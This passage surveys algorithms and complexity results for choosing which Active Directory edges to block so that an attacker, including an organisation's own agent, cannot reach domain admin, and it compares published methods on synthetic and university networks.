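A defender can instead look for the fewest blocks that remove all paths up to a given length. Baier and colleagues showed that this problem, called the length-bounded cut problem, is NP-hard in directed graphs with one entry node, even when the defender only needs to remove paths shorter than five steps. Guo and colleagues use this result to show that the chosen-entry game is NP-hard for pure strategies even if the longest attack path has constant length.

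Short paths do make approximation easier, however. To force the agent to take at least five steps, the defender can find any path of four or fewer steps, remove all its blockable edges, and repeat until no such path is left. Any solution must remove at least one blockable edge from each path found, and these paths have no blockable edges in common, so the method removes at most four times as many edges as necessary.

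Lee's result, which rules out any constant-factor approximation, depends on networks where the required path length can grow without limit. If an attacker can reach a domain administrator in about six steps, the result gives little indication of how far a good approximation will fall short of the optimum.

The difficulty also depends on the network's shape. Gima (2026), in *Extending Courcelle's Theorem with Optimality Predicates*, summarises the known results as of August 2026 in terms of treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree. Length-bounded cut is fixed-parameter tractable for treewidth and the length bound together, but W[1]-hard for treewidth alone if the length bound can be any number. Gima also shows that removing every path up to k steps longer than the current shortest path is fixed-parameter tractable for treewidth and k together, however long that shortest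 path is.

### What the extra steps are worth

All these results measure a plan by the length of the path it leaves. A defender cares about whether the attacker gets through, and that depends on how often each step works. An approximation factor of two could mean leaving three steps where six were possible:

| Chance that each step works | Success over 3 steps | Success over 6 steps | Steps needed to bring success down to 0.5 |
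|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.512 | 0.262 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.857 | 0.735 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.941 | 69 |

The poor plan makes success eight times as likely for an attacker whose steps fail half the time, but it only raises the success rate from 0.941 to 0.970 for one whose steps fail once in a hundred times. Even a perfect plan would be of little use against the second attacker, because cutting its success rate to one half would take a path of 69 steps, which no ordinary enterprise network could force.

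If each step works with probability p and no route in the network has more than L steps, any plan that leaves a route open gives the agent a success rate of at least p^L. For p = 0.99 and L = 10, that is 0.904. The agent's success rate with nothing blocked is then at most 11% higher than under the best plan that falls short of complete separation. Finding that plan is still NP-hard, but it has little value because it improves so little on blocking nothing.

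In Ana's network, where each step works 99% of the time, one block lowers the attacker's success rate from 0.961 to 0.951, and a second lowers it to zero. A defender facing a reliable attacker who chooses the entry node should therefore compute a minimum cut first. If the cut takes more hours than the budget allows, the defender would do better to find the extra hours than to look for the best way to lengthen the attacker's path.

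An attacker's reliability depends partly on retries. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the attacker gets five independent attempts at each step, it gets through three steps with probability 0.91 and six steps with probability 0.83. An attacker that seems unreliable in a single attempt can therefore belong near the bottom of the table.

Longer paths have some value to a defender who monitors them, because each extra step is another chance to detect the attack. If each step carries a 10% risk that someone notices and ends the attack, the success rate is 0.73 over three steps and 0.53 over six, even if nothing else goes wrong. The case against lengthening paths applies to attackers who rarely fail and rarely get caught.

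### Lotteries against a reliable attacker

Guo and colleagues proved that the chosen-entry game is NP-hard for mixed strategies too, but their proof depends on extremely unreliable edges. They start from a vertex cover problem with n vertices and give some edges of the attack graph a success rate of only 1/n⁴. With ten vertices, such an edge works once in 10,000 attempts. They then consider what budget would hold the attacker's success rate to 1/n⁸, which is one in a hundred million. This settles the theoretical question, but few defenders would need to distinguish between success rates this small.

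If unblocked steps always work, a minimum cut gives the best lottery. When the cut has c edges and the defender can block only b of them, the defender picks which b to block at random. Every path crosses the cut, so the lottery blocks each path with probability at least b/c, and the attacker succeeds with probability at most 1 − b/c. No lottery can do better, because there are c paths that share no blockable edge. The attacker can pick one of these paths at random, and b blocks close at most b of them.

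With three separate routes and two blocks, this gives the attacker a one-in-three chance. In the earlier three-route example, where steps sometimes fail, the best lottery left the attacker a chance of 0.279. The rule still assumes that the attacker can't see the result of the draw and tries only once.

### Why random entry nodes keep the problem hard

If the attacker never fails, the chosen-entry game becomes easy, but the random-entry game stays hard. As the chance that each step works approaches one, f(x) approaches one for every remaining path, and the average success rate approaches the share of entry nodes that are still connected. The defender then has to cut off as many entry nodes as possible with b blocks. This is the same problem as in the clique proof, where every path has two steps, so the value of f doesn't affect which plan is best.

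In the five-laptop example, if the attacker chooses the laptop, revoking the rights of any three accounts leaves a success rate of 0.9025, because at least one laptop stays connected. No choice of accounts does better until the budget reaches five, when the defender can protect every laptop by revoking every account's rights. If the laptop is instead chosen at random, revoking three accounts' rights leaves an average success rate from 0.361 to 0.722, depending on which accounts the defender picks. Partial protection is then valuable even against a perfect attacker, but it is hard to choose well.

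An organisation that starts a single agent of its own on a known laptop does not need to average over different agents or starting points. If it assumes that the agent will find any route that exists and rarely fail along it, a minimum cut gives the exact answer.

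## Attackers who probe, adapt and plan

If the defender's budget is too small for a minimum cut, the best plan depends on what the attacker can do after a setback. In the games described so far, the attacker commits to one path, and a failed step ends the attack. But a real intruder who can't crack one password will usually try another account.

### Keeping every foothold

Goel, Neumann and colleagues give the attacker this ability in *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network Based Dynamic Program* (2023), using a model they first presented in 2022. If an attempt on an edge succeeds, the attacker gains control of the next node. If it fails, the attack continues without that edge, and if it is detected, the attack ends. The attacker keeps every node gained and may next try any untried edge that leaves one of them. The defender blocks a fixed number of edges, so attempts on them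 always fail, and the attacker sees which edges are blocked.

The attacker gets only one attempt at each edge. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, defends such a rule by arguing that an exploit's outcome usually depends on the target machine's configuration, so a failed exploit will fail again if the configuration stays the same. The rule suits software flaws better than sessions, since somebody may log in an hour after the first attempt fails.

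Suppose each attempt in Ana's network has an 80% chance of success, a 10% chance of failure and a 10% chance of detection. An adaptive attacker starts on the four-step route. If they can't get any further through the test machine, they still control Ana's account and can try the Helpdesk group.

| Edge blocked | Success of an attacker who follows one path | Success of an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
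| None | 0.410 | 0.469 |
| One on the five-step route only | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| One on the four-step route only | 0.328 | 0.328 |

Against an adaptive attacker, blocking the longer route helps, because it takes away the fallback.

An adaptive attacker must also decide what to try first. Suppose two edges lead from an account to the target. The first works 60% of the time and otherwise leads to detection. The second works half the time and otherwise fails unnoticed. An attacker with a single attempt would choose the first edge and succeed with probability 0.6. An adaptive attacker would try the second edge, then the first if that fails, and succeed with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. When every option is a single edge into the target, the attacker can find the best order by sorting. Choosing an order becomes difficult when routes share edges and each new foothold opens several more edges.

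### When evaluating a plan means counting

A counting problem is to find the number of solutions, such as the number of ways to strike ten names from the guest list so that no quarrelling pair remains. The class #P ("sharp P") contains the counting versions of the problems in NP. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a solution exists exactly when the count is above zero.

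Goel, Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Hardening Active Directory Graphs via Evolutionary Diversity Optimization-based Policies*, prove that the adaptive game contains a counting problem. When every edge in a network works with probability one half and there is no risk of detection, the attacker's best policy is to try every edge within reach. The attacker then reaches the target exactly when the working edges include a complete path. A network with m edges has 2ᵐ equally likely combinations of working and failing edges, so the attacker's success rate is the number of combinations that contain a working path, divided by 2ᵐ. In Ana's network, 11 of the 128 combinations contain one, so the rate is 0.086. Valiant proved in 1979 that counting these combinations is #P-complete (both #P-hard and in #P).

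In that example the attacker knows what to do, and only the success rate is hard to calculate. The risk of detection makes the decision hard as well. Suppose the attacker can either enter such a network or try a single edge that works with a known probability c, and getting to either option carries a 10% risk of detection. The attacker should start with the network if its success rate is higher than c, and with the single edge if it is lower. Anyone who could always identify the right first move could therefore vary c and find the network's exact success rate by binary search, in about m comparisons. This makes finding the best policy #P-hard too.

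The defender faces the same comparison, even with a budget of one. If the only blockable edges are the last edge out of the network and the single edge, the defender should block whichever route is more likely to work. In the earlier games, a budget of one was easy because the defender could try each block and run Dijkstra's algorithm. Those games are hard because there are so many combinations of blocks, whereas in the adaptive game it is hard to evaluate even one block.

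These proofs concern exact answers, so they leave open whether a nearly optimal policy is hard to find. In the example with two options, starting with the worse one lowers the attacker's success rate by only 0.09 times the difference between the two rates, so choosing wrongly between nearly equal options makes almost no difference. Simulation can also estimate a given policy's success rate, usually to within about 0.3 percentage points with 100,000 simulated attacks.

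The exact problem may be even harder than counting. In the Canadian traveller problem, a driver crosses a road network in which some roads are blocked and learns of a blockage only on reaching it. For two decades, theorists knew only that the version with random blockages was #P-hard. In 2012, Fried, Shimony and colleagues proved it PSPACE-complete in *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. Even choosing the driver's first move is PSPACE-hard. Hoffmann calls the intruder's version the Canadian Hacker Problem and points out that a hacker keeps every foothold and so never has to go back. The proof by Fried and colleagues relies on the extra travel when a driver has to turn back, so it does not carry over directly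 to the hacker's version.

### An attacker who can't find the best reply

The attacker's problem is #P-hard, so a strategic agent can't in general compute its best response either. A defender who plans against a perfect response therefore assumes an attacker at least as good as any real one. If the graph and its failure and detection rates are correct, the success rate calculated for that attacker is an upper bound on any real attacker's. The bound may be tight on a small network, where an agent may well find the best response.

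A defender who can't compute the attacker's best response has to plan against an approximation of it. The approximation's success rate is a lower bound on the best response's, so a plan tested this way may look safer than it is.

### Training an attacker and a defence together

Goel and colleagues tested their methods on synthetic graphs. The smallest had 500 computers, 1,493 nodes and 3,456 edges, but only 105 of the nodes had a path to the target. They deleted the other nodes and merged each stretch of path that offers the attacker no choice into a single edge, which left 24 edges. Each edge is untried, gained or failed, so the attack has at most 3²⁴, or about 280 billion, possible states. Most of these never occur, and the rest are few enough for dynamic programming, which works backwards from finished attacks. A state has a value of one if the attacker has reached the target and zero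 if no way to reach it remains. The value of any earlier state is the average value of the possible outcomes of the attacker's best next attempt.

For example, suppose a merged edge stands for three original edges, each with a 20% chance of failure and a 10% chance of detection. The attacker gets through with probability 0.343, is detected with probability 0.219 and fails with probability 0.438. Sometimes the failed edge is also part of another route, and the attacker then loses that route too.

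On larger graphs, Goel and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with a neural network trained to satisfy the same backward rule approximately. They looked for good defences with an evolutionary search that used the network's estimates. The search started from 100 random plans of five blocks each, then repeatedly altered and recombined them. It kept new plans whose estimated success rate was close to the best so far and usually discarded whichever plan added least variety. The surviving plans became training data for the network, and search and training alternated for 100 rounds. Variety matters because the network is unreliable at first, so a search that kept only the plan with the best estimate might settle on one whose estimate was wrong.

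On the 500-computer graphs, trying every plan gave the true optimum for comparison. The tests covered three assumptions about how failure and detection rates are related. In the worst case, the search's plan left the attacker a success rate of 90.49%, against 89.73% for the optimal plan. The neural network had estimated the rate for the search's plan at 87.96%, which made the defence look better than the optimum. The later *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming*, from May 2025, uses a graph neural network, which takes the attack graph itself as input. Averaged over the same three assumptions, its plans left a success rate of 86.40%, against an optimum of 86.32%.

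These gaps are small, but so is the benefit of planning on these graphs. In a separate test by Goel and colleagues, a learned attacker succeeded 88.0% of the time against random plans. The optimal five blocks therefore seem to improve on random ones by only about two percentage points, though the comparison is rough because the tests may have used different entry nodes.

| Computers | Merged edges | Maximum number of states | Success against random plans | Success against the best plan found | Success against the optimal plan |
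|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 88.0% | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| 1,000 | 35 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 52.0% | 41.0% | Unknown |
| 2,000 | 42 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 48.0% | 29.3% | Unknown |
| 4,000 | 111 | 9 × 10⁵² | Not tested | 20.4% | Unknown |

Planning appears to matter much more on the larger graphs, but nobody has been able to check those plans against the optimum. That would require computing the attacker's exact success rate against every possible set of five blocks, and the dynamic program is already too slow to do this for a single set in a network of 1,000 computers. The percentages for the larger graphs come from learned attackers, so a low figure can mean either a good defence or a poor attacker.

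On 1,000 computers, the reported average attacker success rate was 42.1% for the 2022 method and 45.8% for the method of May 2025. The reported optimum on 500 computers is exactly the same for both, so they probably used the same test graphs. The newer method may have trained a stronger attacker or found a worse defence, and it is hard to tell which from the published results. Goel and colleagues found that a stronger attacker raises the figures. They trained one by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for reaching the target), and it did slightly better on average than their earlier network against the same random plans.

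Exact methods do reach this scale on a related problem. Ngo studied where to place honeypots (decoy machines) when some attackers can recognise them and others can't. That problem is also hard, but an integer program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints and whole-number variables) scaled to about 100,000 nodes and a million edges.

### Attacks that need several things at once

Some attacks need several things at once, such as Omar's password and a connection to the right server, and a single edge can't represent that combination. Researchers in automated planning describe these attacks as actions with preconditions and effects. In an example from Hoffmann, an exploit requires control of one machine, a connection to a second, and a particular Windows version and service on the second. Its effect is control of the second machine. If the connections and software never change, control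 of the first machine is the only precondition the attacker has to achieve, so the action reduces to an ordinary edge.

Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Planning*, turned this into a game. The defender takes a series of actions, such as revoking rights, and the attacker then plans from the resulting situation. Their algorithm searches the defender's possible plans and uses an optimal planner to find the attacker's reply to each. They found it "quite feasible in practice" in several test domains.

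Behnke and Steinmetz (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*, prove that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, as the attacker's problem already is without a defender. Actions can undo the effects of earlier ones, so a plan may need exponentially many steps, just as a counter with n binary digits passes through 2ⁿ values. Adding a defender keeps the problem in PSPACE, because polynomial memory is enough to go through the situations the defender can create and test each one.

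If plans are limited to polynomially many steps, deciding whether any attack works becomes NP-complete, and deciding whether any defence stops every attack becomes complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. One can check a proposed attack by carrying it out step by step, but checking a proposed defence means ruling out every attack. Each higher level adds another alternating move, and most theorists expect each level to be harder than the one below.

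Behnke and Steinmetz also looked for restrictions that make the problem easier. In one case, every action has a single effect and only positive preconditions, so it can require the attacker to have certain things but never to lack anything. Finding an attack is then easy because gaining a right never blocks a later action. The attacker can take every available action that gains something, and repeat until there is nothing new to gain. Each round adds at least one item to a finite list, so the process ends quickly.

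Deciding whether the defender can make the goal unreachable is nevertheless NP-complete. Suppose Ana and Omar both have administrator rights on every system in a company, and each system needs one of them to maintain it. The defender can revoke either person's rights on a system, but not both. The attacker knows several ways to reach the goal, each of which needs a combination of rights. One might need Ana's rights on the mail and backup servers and Omar's on payroll. The defender has to choose a maintainer for each system so that every attack lacks at least one of the rights it needs.

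This is the 3-SAT problem in another form. Choosing Ana or Omar corresponds to setting a variable to true or false, and each recipe rules out one combination of three choices. A proposed set of maintainers is quick to check against the recipes, so the problem is also in NP.

No budget limits how many rights the defender can revoke in this example. Revoking both people's rights everywhere would stop every recipe. The problem is hard because maintenance has to continue, so each revocation forces the defender to leave another right in place.

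If the defender has a budget and wants to maximize the cost of the attack, the problem moves up to the second level. Finding the attacker's minimum-cost plan is already NP-complete, because one action may serve several parts of the plan and the attacker has to work out which combination costs least. In an ordinary attack graph, that plan is just a shortest path.

### Which assumption adds the most difficulty

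| What the attacker can do | Finding the attacker's best reply | Finding the best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one path from a chosen entry node without failing | Easy | Easy |
| Follow one path whose steps may fail | Easy | NP-hard |
| Continue from any foothold after a failure | #P-hard | #P-hard, even with one block |
| Combine rights, at any cost | Easy | NP-complete |
| Combine rights as cheaply as possible | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
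| Use any actions in a short plan | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
| Use any actions in a plan of any length | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Letting the attacker combine rights, or use any actions in a short plan, puts the defender's problem one level above the attacker's in the polynomial hierarchy. Letting the attacker continue after a failure has a larger effect, because it turns the attacker's problem from a shortest-path search into one at least as hard as exact counting. By Toda's theorem, a fast method for exact counting would give a fast method for every problem in the hierarchy, including those on the second level.

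The jump depends on random failures. If every attempt either succeeds or leads to detection, a fallback is useless, and the attacker's best response is again a single shortest path. A defender can also avoid the counting problem by assuming that every edge works and that nobody detects the attacker. This overstates what an intruder can do, but it is close to the earlier assumption about an organisation's own agent, under which a minimum cut was the exact answer.

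A similar simplification works for attacks that need a combination of rights. The defender can assume that any one of the required rights is enough, which turns each recipe into ordinary edges. If the defender can revoke each right on the graph individually, a minimum cut stops every real attack that the recipes describe. This plan is quick to compute, but it may revoke rights that the agent could have safely kept.

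## Exact algorithms that exploit the shape of enterprise networks

Finding the best blocks is NP-hard in both the random-entry and the chosen-entry game. Yet Guo and colleagues solved the chosen-entry game exactly for networks of up to 12,001 nodes, in a tenth of a second or less on a desktop computer. These results are compatible because the hardness proofs concern the hardest networks. The fast algorithms rely on short attack paths and an attack graph that is close to a tree, two features that Guo and colleagues expect in ordinary Active Directory networks.

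### Short paths and few exceptions

The title of the first BloodHound talk, *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, alludes to the idea that about six acquaintances link any two people. Guo and colleagues likewise expect only a few steps between an intern's account and the chief executive's, though they call this an "unproven observation". The observation concerns shortest paths, since an attacker would use those, but longer paths may also exist.

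The tree-like structure arises because administrators usually organise accounts by the organisation chart, so human resources forms one branch and marketing another. An edge between branches is an exception, made for instance when someone in human resources needs data on a marketing computer.

An attack graph becomes much simpler, and closer to a tree, once the defender discards the nodes that have no path to the target. One test network, which a program generated for an imaginary organisation with 2,000 computers, has 5,997 nodes and 18,795 edges, about three times as many edges as a tree of that size. Guo and colleagues found that only 339 of those nodes had a path to the target, and a single search backwards from the target finds them. In a similar network with 500 computers, only 12 of the nodes left after this search have more than one outgoing edge, and none has more than three.

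Both games stay hard even if no path exceeds a fixed length, so each exact algorithm needs a condition beyond short paths, such as a small budget or few exceptions to the tree.

### Branching on one shortest path

A defender with a small budget can use a method much like the host's method for the guest list. Guo and colleagues adapted it from the work of Golovach and Thilikos for the random-entry game.

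The algorithm picks any entry node and finds its shortest path to the target. Either the final plan blocks an edge on this path, or the entry node keeps the path and the algorithm can set that node aside. A path with l steps offers at most l edges to block. The algorithm tries each of them, as well as the option of setting the entry node aside, and then repeats the procedure on what is left. With a budget of b and s entry nodes, the number of plans to evaluate is therefore

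c(b, s) = l × c(b − 1, s) + c(b, s − 1)

The first term covers the choices that use up a block, and the second covers setting an entry node aside. With no budget left there is one plan, so c(0, s) = 1. With one entry node left, the algorithm has to block its path or gain nothing, so c(b, 1) = lᵇ. The solution is

c(b, s) = lᵇ × C(b + s − 1, b)

where C(b + s − 1, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from b + s − 1. Evaluating a plan takes time proportional to the number of nodes, n, so the total cost is this number times n.

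The next table assumes six-step paths, 339 relevant nodes and a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

| Entry nodes | Budget | Plans to evaluate | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7,776 | 0.003 seconds |
| 1 | 10 | 6.0 × 10⁷ | 20 seconds |
| 20 | 5 | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 13 years |

With 20 entry nodes, doubling the budget from five to ten multiplies the computation by almost four million. Much of this computation comes from averaging over entry nodes. In the chosen-entry game, a single artificial entry node can replace the real ones, as in a minimum-cut problem, and the number of plans falls to lᵇ. The number also falls to lᵇ when an organisation starts its own agent on a known laptop.

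These are worst-case figures. In a test on the network with 5,997 nodes, with five random entry nodes and a budget of ten, the algorithm took 5.5 seconds on average. By the formula, six-step paths would take several hours. The test was likely faster because only about a fifth of the edges were blockable, so a typical path had one or two edges to choose from instead of six. The best plans left the attacker with an average success rate of 0.308, compared with 0.483 for greedy blocking, which found an optimal plan in only one of ten trials.

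### Solving the network piece by piece

With a larger budget, the defender needs a method that doesn't try every combination of blocks. If a few nodes separate one part of the network from the rest, the defender can solve that part independently and keep only a short summary of the result.

In Ana's network, both routes run from Ana's account to Omar's and share nothing in between. Each route affects the rest of the network only through the number of blocks the defender places on it and its length after those blocks.

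| Part of the network | Blocks used | Steps from Ana's account to Omar's |
|---|---|---|
| Through the test machine | 0 | 2 |
| Through the test machine | 1 | No route |
| Through the Helpdesk group | 0 | 3 |
| Through the Helpdesk group | 1 | No route |
| Both together | 0 | 2 |
| Both together | 1 | 3 |
| Both together | 2 | No route |

The last three rows combine the first four. One block could also close the Helpdesk route, but the algorithm drops that plan because it leaves a path of two steps, the same as with no blocks. With the step from the laptop and the step to Domain Admins added, the path has four steps with no blocks and five with one block, and two blocks leave no path.

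A tree decomposition applies this idea to a whole network. It puts the nodes into overlapping sets, called bags, and connects the bags in a tree. Both ends of every edge must appear together in some bag, and the bags that contain any given node must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a network is the smallest width among all its decompositions. A tree has treewidth one. Ana's network has treewidth two, because its two routes form a loop.

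The algorithm works from the outermost bags inwards. At each bag it keeps the possible combinations of distances and blocks used, and discards all information about nodes it has finished processing. Like the exact calculation for adaptive attackers, this is dynamic programming, but each step processes a bag of nodes instead of a state of the attack.

Guo and colleagues first did this for networks without cycles, with a running time of at most about (l + 2)^(w+1) × b² × n for treewidth w. The l + 2 arises because a node can be zero to l steps from the target or have no path to it. With six-step paths, the first factor is 4,096 for a treewidth of three but 8.6 billion for a treewidth of ten. On the network with 5,997 nodes, they removed four nodes to eliminate the cycles, and the program then took 0.007 seconds. Greedy blocking was also optimal in all ten trials on this network, because it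 was so close to a tree. When they added duplicate routes, greedy blocking failed in four of ten trials.

Cycles make the summary larger. A path can leave a finished part of the network and re-enter it elsewhere, so the algorithm must record the distance between every two nodes in the bag. The later version by Guo and colleagues does this in up to H^(2w²) × b² × w² × n steps, where H is the number of different success rates a path can have. If H is eight, the first factor is about 17 million for a treewidth of two and 1.8 × 10¹⁶ for a treewidth of three. In practice the algorithm meets only a small share of these combinations, but the formula explains why a slightly less tree-like network can take so much longer.

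Theoretical work on treewidth has continued in 2026. Gima's algorithm removes every path that is at most k steps longer than the shortest one. It handles weighted edges and runs in time proportional to n² when treewidth and k are fixed. The theorem sets no practical limit on how fast the constant grows with treewidth, so the algorithm may be too slow to use. *Structural Tractability Frontiers for Metric Repair* (2026) covers several pairs of nodes at once, which would suit a defender who wants to keep contractors away from backups and the helpdesk away from payroll. The method adds an edge between the two nodes of each pair, and its running time depends on the treewidth of the enlarged graph. If all the pairs share one target, the treewidth increases by at most one, because it is enough to add that target to every bag of the tree decomposition. With separate targets, the treewidth can increase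 much more unless short paths connect the pairs and few of these paths cross at any one node.

### Compressing chains into an integer program

Most nodes in a pruned attack graph have a single outgoing edge, so an attacker who reaches one has no choice about where to go next. The attacker chooses a path only at splitting nodes, which have two or more outgoing edges.

Guo and colleagues first used this to guess the attacker's choices instead of the defender's. At each splitting node, the attacker either takes one of the exits or finds none worth taking. With 12 splitting nodes and at most three exits from each, there are at most 4¹², or about 17 million, combinations. For each combination, the algorithm works out which defence would make those choices the attacker's best response. The defence must leave the chosen routes open and block any rejected route that would have been better for the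 attacker. The remaining graph is a tree, on which greedy blocking is optimal, so the algorithm uses any leftover budget there. It then keeps the best plan across all combinations.

Guo and colleagues later replaced the guessing with an integer program. They start at each entry node and each exit of a splitting node, and follow the edges until they reach another splitting node or the target. They call each such chain a non-splitting path. Ana's network has three:

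- from Ana's laptop to Ana's account
- from Ana's account through the test machine to Domain Admins
- from Ana's account through the Helpdesk group to Domain Admins

The defender never needs more than one block on a chain. The best edge to block is the blockable one nearest its end, because other chains may have joined by then and the same block closes them too. If the first and last edges in Ana's network must stay, the candidates are Omar's sessions on the test machine and on the file server. Let x be 1 if the defender blocks the first session and 0 if not, and let y do the same for the second. Let r(laptop) and r(account) be the attacker's best success rates from those two nodes. If each step works 95% of the time, the program is to make r(laptop) as small as possible, subject to these constraints:

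| Constraint | Reason |
|---|---|
| r(laptop) ≥ 0.95 × r(account) | The first chain has one step and no blockable edge |
| r(account) ≥ 0.857 − x | The test-machine chain has three steps, and 0.95³ = 0.857 |
| r(account) ≥ 0.815 − y | The Helpdesk chain has four steps, and 0.95⁴ = 0.815 |
| x + y ≤ b | The defender can afford b blocks |
| x and y are 0 or 1 | A session is either open or blocked |
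| r(laptop) and r(account) are between 0 and 1 | They are probabilities |

The constraints require the attacker's success rate to be at least that of any open chain. Minimising r(laptop) then makes it equal to that of the best open chain. If x is 1, the second constraint requires only that r(account) be at least −0.143, so the blocked chain no longer matters. The success rate is again 0.815 without blocks, 0.774 with one and zero with two.

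Solvers usually begin by letting x and y be fractions. With a budget of one, the best fractional answer sets x to about 0.52 and y to about 0.48, for a success rate of 0.32. This is a lower bound on the success rate of any real plan, though no real plan achieves it. The solver then tries x = 0 and x = 1 separately and gets 0.815 and 0.774. On a larger problem, it can discard a whole group of plans as soon as the group's best fractional answer is worse than a real plan it has already found. The search may still take exponential time, but it often ends early, and the final plan comes with a proof that it is optimal.

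The size of the program depends on the number of chains, not on n. A company could add ten thousand machines with one exit each without enlarging the program, provided none of them were entry nodes. Cycles cause no difficulty.

Guo and colleagues extended the program to lotteries by letting x and y be probabilities. Subtracting x no longer gives the right success rate, because a chain that the defender blocks half the time should keep half its rate. Logarithms turn the products into sums but make the budget constraint a curve. They replaced the curve with short straight pieces, once from above and once from below. One version gives a lottery that the defender can use, and the other gives a bound on how good any lottery can be. If the two results are close, the lottery is nearly optimal.

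### Running times and success rates

Guo and colleagues compared the methods on three generated networks, the largest with 12,001 nodes and 45,780 edges. They ran ten trials for each network and budget. In each trial, they randomly chose 20 of the 40 nodes furthest from the target as entry nodes. They also chose the blockable edges at random, favoring edges further from the target because those tend to concern individual employees rather than servers and administrators. The table shows the attacker's average success rate under each kind of plan and the average time each exact algorithm took.

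| Nodes | Budget | Greedy blocking | Best fixed plan | Near-optimal lottery | Dynamic program | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,997 | 5 | 0.521 | 0.480 | 0.335 | 0.10 s | 0.01 s |
| 12,001 | 5 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.179 | 15,366 s | 0.06 s |
| 3,015 | 5 | 0.448 | 0.409 | 0.303 | Too slow | 0.09 s |
| 5,997 | 10 | 0.499 | 0.263 | 0.270 | 0.18 s | 0.01 s |
| 12,001 | 10 | 0.376 | 0.117 | 0.023 | Too slow | 0.03 s |
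| 3,015 | 10 | 0.448 | 0.315 | 0.191 | Too slow | 0.10 s |

The shape of the network mattered more than its size. The smallest network, which came from a different generator, was the least like a tree, and the integer program took longer on it than on the other two. On the largest network with a budget of five, the dynamic program took over four hours, while the integer program found equally good plans in 0.06 seconds. Guo and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning system to make the dynamic program's decisions one at a time. On the smallest network with a budget of ten, it reached 0.319, close to the optimum of 0.315, but needed four hours of training.

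On the largest network, five extra blocks did not improve greedy blocking but lowered the best fixed plan's rate from 0.373 to 0.117. Ten blocks were probably enough for complete separation in most trials, so the average combines zeros with ordinary success rates. If three trials out of ten stayed open at the earlier rate, the average would be about 0.11. Longer paths can't explain the drop, because each session works 80% of the time and a path with a success rate of 0.117 would need about ten sessions.

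A minimum cut would have found the same complete separations without an integer program. The exact algorithm is needed for the other trials, where its benefit seems smaller. With a budget of five, the best fixed plan lowered the success rate by 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points compared with greedy blocking.

The lotteries did much better in five of the six rows. On the largest network with a budget of ten, the lottery left a success rate of 0.023, compared with a calculated lower bound of 0.014. The exception is the 5,997-node network with a budget of ten, where the lottery did slightly worse than the best fixed plan. Guo and colleagues capped every blocking probability at 0.99 to keep the logarithms finite, so their lotteries never closed a route completely.

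### Networks with a hundred thousand nodes

*A Scalable Double Oracle Algorithm for Hardening Large Active Directory Systems* (Zhang, Ward and colleagues, 2023) solves the chosen-entry game for fixed plans on much larger networks. It leaves out lotteries because an attacker can scan for the edges that remain after the draw. The algorithm builds up a list of only the attack paths that matter, and it doesn't need the network to have a small treewidth or few chains.

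The list starts with the attacker's best path in the original network. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. An integer program looks for a set of at most b edges that blocks every path on the list.
2. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the attacker's best path in the network without those edges.
3. That path joins the list, and the algorithm deletes any listed path that is longer, where length is the sum of the logarithmic edge lengths.

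The algorithm stops when b blocks can't block every path on the list, and the plan from the previous round is then optimal. The attacker's best open path under that plan was the newest one on the list, and every other listed path is at least as good for the attacker. Any other plan with b blocks leaves at least one listed path open, so it can't do better.

In Ana's network with a budget of one, the list starts with the four-step route. The algorithm blocks one of its edges, and the attacker switches to the five-step route, which joins the list. The two routes share no blockable edge, so one block can't cut both. The algorithm stops after two paths, having proved that five steps is the best possible result.

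On generated networks with almost 100,000 nodes and up to about 1.9 million edges, the algorithm finished within seconds, while the earlier integer programs took over an hour. The network's size and the number of entry nodes had no clear effect on the running time, but the budget did. The time may grow exponentially with the budget, Zhang and colleagues report, and some runs reached their one-hour limit. Fixed-parameter theory leads one to expect exponential growth in the budget but not in n, although Zhang and colleagues proved no such bound for their algorithm.

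They also compared their plans with GoodHound, an open-source tool that ranks edges by how many shortest paths cross them. An administrator who followed GoodHound's ranking sometimes had to remove thousands of edges to eliminate the attacker's best paths, even though removing fewer than 20 well-chosen edges would have been enough. This is because the attacker can often go around a high-ranking edge, even if it lies on many paths.

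The speed depends on the chosen-entry rule, under which one path decides the score. Zhang, Ward and Nguyen studied a defender who wants to disconnect as many entry nodes as possible, which is the goal in the clique construction. They found that exact algorithms usually struggle to converge on this problem, which suggests that its hardness matters in practice. They designed an exact algorithm that can stop at any time and return its best plan so far. *High-Order Graph Models and their Applications in Active Directory Security*, a later thesis from the same university, presents an algorithm that disconnects more entry nodes than its predecessor with less computation.

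### How real networks compare

Organisations keep their attack graphs secret, so researchers have mostly used synthetic graphs from generators. A generator's author decides how groups, sessions and rights connect, and an algorithm may be fast only because of those decisions.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their algorithm on a real university's attack graph with 55,949 nodes and 625,835 edges, and it was fast there too. But their data did not cover the full system, and a few removals were enough to separate the entry nodes from the target, so they tested only a budget of five.

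Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen, in *ADSynth*, compared generated networks with a university graph of about 100,000 nodes and 1.2 million edges. ADSynth is their own generator, which follows Microsoft's advice on separating accounts by privilege and then adds typical mistakes. They found large differences between the university network and the output of the older generators:

| Measure | Older generators | University network |
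|---|---|---|
| Largest share of shortest paths through one node | 20–40% | Over 80% |
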